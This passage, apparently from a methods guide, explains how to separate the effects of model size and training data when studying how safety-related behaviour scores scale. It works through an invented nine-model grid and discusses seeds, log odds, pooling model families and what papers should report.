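One objection to tuning each cell separately is that learning rates can affect how easily a model forgets its safety training, so a difference between two cells might come from their settings and not from N or D. This is a reason to keep the settings constant when studying the effect of N and D under one fixed recipe. But most questions about size concern models that developers have trained competently, and for those questions each cell should get settings that suit it. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, fitting a separate recipe for each architecture they compared because badly scaled settings can make a good design look worse as it grows.

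Researchers should choose settings by pretraining loss, never by the safety score, and should write down the rule before the main runs begin. They can then retrain one cell that takes little compute, using another cell's settings. If the 100-million-parameter model's safety score barely changes, the settings probably don't explain the trend, at least among small models.

### Text, tokenizer and seeds

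The simplest way to give every run comparable text is to shuffle the corpus once and train each model on the first D tokens. A longer run then trains on everything a shorter one did, followed by more text from the same sources. If the runs include a final stage on a special data mix, like those developers use, that stage should take up the same share of every run.

With a corpus of 200 billion tokens, five of the six runs in the grid never repeat any text, but the largest model's long run goes through the corpus 3.2 times. Any increase in memorization in that run could come from the repeats. The five-run design avoids this problem because its longest run is 160 billion tokens. If a team can't avoid repeats, giving every run the same number of them may still affect model sizes differently. Chen and colleagues review work that found larger models overfit more on repeated text and need more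 weight decay to prevent it.

For a memorization or poisoning test, the researcher also has to choose whether to plant a fixed number of passages or make them a fixed share of the training text.

All the models should share a tokenizer and have similar width-to-depth ratios. Embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models, so a ladder can keep tokens per parameter fixed either with embeddings counted or without them, but not both, and the choice has to be made before training. For example, suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter with embeddings counted. Without embeddings, the ratio is 32 for a 100-million-parameter model with a width of 768 and 21 for a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a width of 2,048.

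Each seed should change both the initial parameters and the order of the text. Within one repetition of the grid, every model can use the same order, so that an odd stretch of text affects all the cells alike. The next repetition uses a new shuffle. Comparing repetitions shows how much the slopes vary by chance, which matters more than how much any single model varies.

### Two ladders from 2026

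The design of a ladder limits what a study can conclude from it. In a study from Meta, Lomeli and colleagues used a single ratio of training tokens to parameters throughout their ladder. The token counts in their appendix give about 200 tokens per non-embedding parameter, while the stated training length implies 160. If the parameter count also includes one embedding table, the ratio rises with model size, from about 68 in the smallest model to 182 in the largest.

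Lomeli and colleagues studied ways to make models faster by setting more of their activations to exactly zero. A single ratio of tokens to parameters works well for comparing such methods at each size. But they also conclude that larger models are easier to make sparse. Without any added pressure towards zeros, the share of zeros was 6 percentage points higher at 1.84 billion parameters than at 70 million.

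Training data grew 24-fold between those two models, so the rise could be an effect of data, and the ladder cannot separate that from an effect of size. Lomeli and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of sparsity grew with training data and hardly depended on size. In their own 810-million-parameter model, the share of zeros rose from 61% to 69% with longer training after the switch to a new activation function. Some of that increase may come from the model adjusting to the switch, but it is larger than the increase they attribute to size.

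The other study, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), varied the ratio from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter in models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It kept the text mixture, tokenizer and training set-up the same. The ratios 10 and 160 alone would pass the screen, with V/τ = 1.47. The study was about looping, which sends text through the same layers several times to get more computation from the same parameters.

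Their conclusions changed with both model size and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Extra loops brought more consistent gains at high ratios, while at low ratios the gains levelled off or reversed sooner. At 100 and 200 million parameters, the best way to arrange a small number of loops depended on the ratio. At 500 million, looping the whole model gave the lowest loss as the ratio rose. Training only at 10 tokens per parameter might have led a team to give up on deeper looping too early, and training only small models might have led it to pick a different arrangement.

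Even this grid covers fewer loop counts at larger sizes, where runs take more compute. Ekbote and colleagues tried up to 32 loops at 70 and 100 million parameters, up to 8 from 200 to 500 million, and up to 4 at 1 billion. The reversals at very high loop counts were clearest at the two smallest sizes, but those were also the only sizes they tested beyond 8 loops. Readers can compare all the sizes only up to 4 loops, which limits what the grid can show about whether larger models tolerate more loops.

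## Fitting the results and wording the claim

Suppose a team has trained nine models, one for each combination of three sizes and three amounts of text, and measured how often each shows some unwanted behaviour. The scores below are made-up percentages of test prompts on which each model shows the behaviour. They combine the slopes from the earlier examples, +4 points per tenfold rise in size and −6 points per tenfold rise in data, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. Because the true slopes are known, we can check each fit against them.

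| | 30 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 42.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 |
| 1 billion parameters | 44.7 | 41.2 | 34.3 |
| 10 billion parameters | 50.5 | 44.9 | 37.4 |

The first step is to plot score against log N, with a separate line for each amount of data. Here all three lines rise, and the lines for more data are lower. The line for 30 billion tokens seems to bend upwards, rising by 2.0 points and then by 5.8, but each model's score has 1 point of noise, so the bend could be chance.

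### One ladder, then the whole grid

The middle column is a fixed-data ladder. The diagonal from top left to bottom right is a fixed-ratio ladder at 300 tokens per parameter, and the other diagonal is a fixed-compute ladder. The table gives the slope from each fit, with its standard error.

| Models in the fit | Slope on log N | Slope on log D | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data (3) | 4.65 ± 0.7 | none | a = 4 |
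| Fixed ratio (3) | −2.65 ± 0.7 | none | a + b = −2 |
| Fixed compute (3) | 11.05 ± 0.7 | none | a − b = 10 |
| Whole grid (9) | 4.35 ± 0.4 | −6.30 ± 0.4 | a = 4, b = −6 |

Only the grid allows separate estimates of both slopes. On either diagonal, log N and log D are collinear, so some software drops one of them without warning and reports a coefficient labelled "log N" that is actually a + b or a − b.

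A fit to one ladder can also be badly wrong for models outside that ladder. The fixed-ratio line gives 37.8 for a model with 10 billion parameters, but the model of that size trained on 300 billion tokens scored 44.9.

### The interaction and a held-out size

The next step is to centre log N and log D by subtracting their averages, then add their product as an interaction term. Without centring, the coefficient on log N is the effect of size at log D = 0, which is a training run of one token.

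In this grid the interaction is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.3. At the upper end, the size slope would be 3.1 at 30 billion tokens and 5.6 at 3 trillion. The team can report that it found no clear interaction but can't rule one out.

To check the fit, the team leaves out the three largest models and refits the equation to the other six, without the interaction term. The slopes are 4.5 and −6.2. The predicted scores at 10 billion parameters are 50.7, 44.6 and 38.4, and the actual scores were 50.5, 44.9 and 37.4. The largest miss is 1.0 point, while noise alone would typically cause misses of about 1.7 points.

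This supports a straight line up to 10 billion parameters but gives little evidence about 100 billion. When Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how often the largest Pythia model would solve mathematics problems, their forecasts became reliable only once the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute.

### Counting prompts as if they were models

Suppose each of the nine models answered 10,000 prompts. A regression that treated all 90,000 answers as independent would give the size slope a standard error of 0.2, half the correct value. With a million prompts per model, the regression would give 0.02, but the correct value would still be close to 0.4. With more prompts, the team can measure these nine models more precisely, but it can't learn how much the scores would change if it trained the models again.

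Results can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, across fine-tuning runs, this variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. Average scores can hide differences between runs. In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on most tasks but agreed only moderately in their answers to individual questions.

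*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study modelled on the Stroop effect from psychology, shows how much the choice of grouping unit can change the uncertainty of an estimate. It estimated one coefficient from 7,744 observations in several ways and got 0.114 each time. The 95% interval was 0.08 to 0.15 when the analysis grouped the observations only by test item, but 0.01 to 0.21 when it used random effects for both items and models. The p-value rose from less than a billionth to 0.025.

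The simplest remedy is to compute one score per training run and fit the line to those scores. A mixed-effects model is an alternative that keeps the individual answers and gives each run and each prompt its own random offset. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used such offsets to analyze 312 further training runs started from checkpoints of only 27 original runs.

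### Too few sizes to estimate the noise

The standard errors in the table of fits assume a known noise of 1 point. If the team has to estimate the noise from the three models in the middle column, fitting a line leaves only one degree of freedom. The 95% interval for the size slope is then −2.3 to 11.6, even though the points lie close to the line. The same calculation on all nine models gives 3.3 to 5.4.

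A fit with as many coefficients as models leaves nothing for estimating noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) had this problem, with one seed per configuration. An indirect method, which assumes most effects are close to zero, estimated the noise at 0.0102 nats of loss, but repeated runs later gave an estimate of 0.0036.

A team doesn't have to repeat the training of every model. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers but repeated the training for only five, and pooled the variation between seeds. For its main comparisons, it counted a difference as real only if it was at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. If each model's score had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, that threshold would be about 2.8 points. The 2.0-point difference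 between the two smallest models at 30 billion tokens would fall below it, even though size does have an effect.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models and suggested five models as a safe minimum for predicting loss. They found that different initializations could change loss by up to about 4%, roughly the improvement another study got by doubling the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. They recommend using spare compute to train models of more sizes rather than to repeat runs with more seeds. This is good advice for prediction, but a safety study needs at least a few repeated runs, because without them a curved trend can look like noise.

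Repeats also help to catch bad runs. Two of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias* were outliers, both at 410 million parameters and with spikes in loss during training. If the largest model in the middle column had been off by 6 points, the slope would have changed by 3.

### Scores near 0 or 100%

If the odds of a behaviour triple with every tenfold rise in size, its rate could go from 10% to 25, 50, 75, 90, 96 and 99%. The effect of size on the odds is the same at every step, but the increase in percentage points grows from 15 to 25 and then shrinks to about 2.

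Fitting raw scores can create a false interaction between model size and token count. If more data moves the models from the middle of the score range to the top, a tenfold rise in size might add 25 points at the low token count and 6 at the high one. A paper could then report that size matters less with more data. Fitting the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the problem in this example, and Marosi and Antal analyse their scores this way.

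Between about 20% and 80%, percentages and log odds usually lead to the same conclusion, so percentages are fine for the nine invented models. Log odds are harder to read, and a paper that uses them should convert the result back to percentages, for example "from 50% to 75%". They are also undefined at exactly 0% or 100%.

### Pooling families

In two hypothetical families of models, the score rises by 4 points per tenfold increase in size. The first family has models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters, which score 40 and 44. The second has models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, which score 34 and 38. A single line fitted to all four scores falls by 1 point per tenfold increase in size, but a fit that gives each family its own intercept recovers the 4-point rise.

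Families can also differ in slope. Choshen and colleagues found large differences between families in every constant of the loss formula. With two or three families, reporting each slope separately is best. With many, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average slope and how much individual families' slopes vary around it.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, asked whether larger open models have a smaller gap between their accuracy on exam questions in the original language and in English translation. They fitted the log odds of a correct answer on log N, language and their interaction, with an intercept and a size slope for each family. The estimated interaction was slightly in the direction of a narrower gap, but its interval included zero. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence of narrowing, which is better than saying that size makes no difference.

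However, their regression doesn't let the language gap itself differ between families. In their accuracy table, the gap on questions that don't depend on region narrows with size in four of the five families with more than one size. In Gemma 3, it falls from 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.0 at 27 billion. In the fifth family, Apertus, it stays at 9.2. Differences between families may therefore be hiding a narrowing within them. The regression also has no term for training tokens, so even a clear result would have shown how the gap differs in larger released models, not the effect of size with the amount of training data held fixed.

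### When there is only one ladder

With a single ladder, the best a researcher can do is borrow a range for the data slope. On a ladder with steepness g,

size slope = observed trend − g × data slope

Suppose the team had trained only the three fixed-ratio models, where g = 1 and the trend is −2.65. If other studies suggest that ten times more data lowers this kind of score by 3 to 9 points, the size slope is between 0.35 and 6.35. That range widens to about −1 to 8 if we allow for noise of two standard errors in the trend. The behaviour therefore probably increases with size when data is held fixed, although it decreases when size and data increase together.

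It also helps to report the data slope at which the conclusion would change. Bias scores for Cerebras-GPT rise 8.1 points per tenfold increase in size, so size alone raises bias unless the data slope is above about 8.1. The two rough estimates from comparing that family with Pythia were 4 and 5.7, so the conclusion holds under both, but not by a wide margin.

The best source for the range is results from the same safety test on checkpoints or finished models of one size from another family. A slope for pretraining loss is a poor substitute, because a safety score may respond to data quite differently. Even for loss, borrowed values are unreliable. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for size from earlier work and estimated the rest from smaller models in the target family. Their error was below 1% when they predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints,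 but 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters in OPT. A borrowed range should therefore be wide, and the researcher should choose it before seeing how it affects the answer.

### Sentences that match the design

The numbers below come from the invented grid, except in the row on a released family.

| Design | What the paper can say | The overclaim it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | "At 300 billion training tokens, the behaviour rose by about 5 points per tenfold increase in size." | "The behaviour gets worse with scale." |
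| Fixed ratio | "With size and data growing together at 300 tokens per parameter, the behaviour fell by about 3 points per tenfold increase in size." | "Larger models are safer." |
| Fixed compute | "For the same training compute, a tenfold larger model trained on a tenth of the text showed the behaviour about 11 points more often." | "Size raises the behaviour by 11 points." |
| Grid | "Between 30 billion and 3 trillion tokens, a tenfold rise in size added 4.4 points (95% interval 3.3 to 5.4). We found no clear interaction with data." | "Size and data act independently." |
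| One ladder and a borrowed range | "If ten times more data lowers the score by 3 to 9 points, our trend implies a size effect of 0.4 to 6.4 points, before noise." | "After controlling for data, size raises the score." |
| A released family with mixed token counts | "Among the Gemma 3 models, larger ones scored higher. Their training data also differed." | "Only size differed between the models." |

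A flat trend also needs careful wording. Others can use a result like "We found no clear trend, and our data are compatible with a change of up to 3 points in either direction", whereas "size has no effect" usually goes beyond the evidence.

### What papers leave out

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling trends, mostly in language models. Of these, 40 described the training set-up, 29 described the evaluation and 28 described how they fitted the curve. Only 19 shared analysis code, and 17 shared scores or checkpoints. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute.

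Li and colleagues also refitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. The results changed dramatically when they used one learning rate for every model size instead of the best one for each, and when they changed the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the fit. At large compute budgets, fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the optimum below 18, and fits to runs with at least 22 put it above 22. In some datasets, even changing the starting values for the fitting software changed the answer.

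They advise against taking the logarithm of loss just to turn a power law into a straight line, because this exaggerates errors at small values. The regression on the nine models avoids that problem, since it takes the logarithms of N and D but not of the score.

In their study of the Chinchilla results, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiplying every parameter count by the same factor left the fitted size exponent largely unchanged, but adding a constant to every count changed it much more. The exponent rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the shift went from about 40 million parameters too few to 40 million too many. The largest shifts were nearly the size of the smallest model, which had 42 million parameters. Leaving out embeddings can cause a similar error.

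A paper that compares sizes should therefore report at least the following for every model:

- **Parameters:** N, and whether it includes embeddings and inactive experts.
- **Training tokens:** D, including any final stage on different text.
- **Repeats:** the number of passes through the corpus.
- **Ratio:** tokens per parameter, using the stated N.
- **Schedule:** the peak learning rate, and whether the decay had finished.
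- **Origin:** trained from scratch, distilled or pruned, and from which model.
- **Seeds:** the number of separate training runs behind the score.

The entry for Pythia 1B would state that the model has 1.01 billion parameters, including embeddings, and was trained from scratch with one seed on 300 billion tokens, or about 300 tokens per parameter. It would also state that training covered less than one pass over the data and that the cosine decay finished at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The paper should also give that peak rate.
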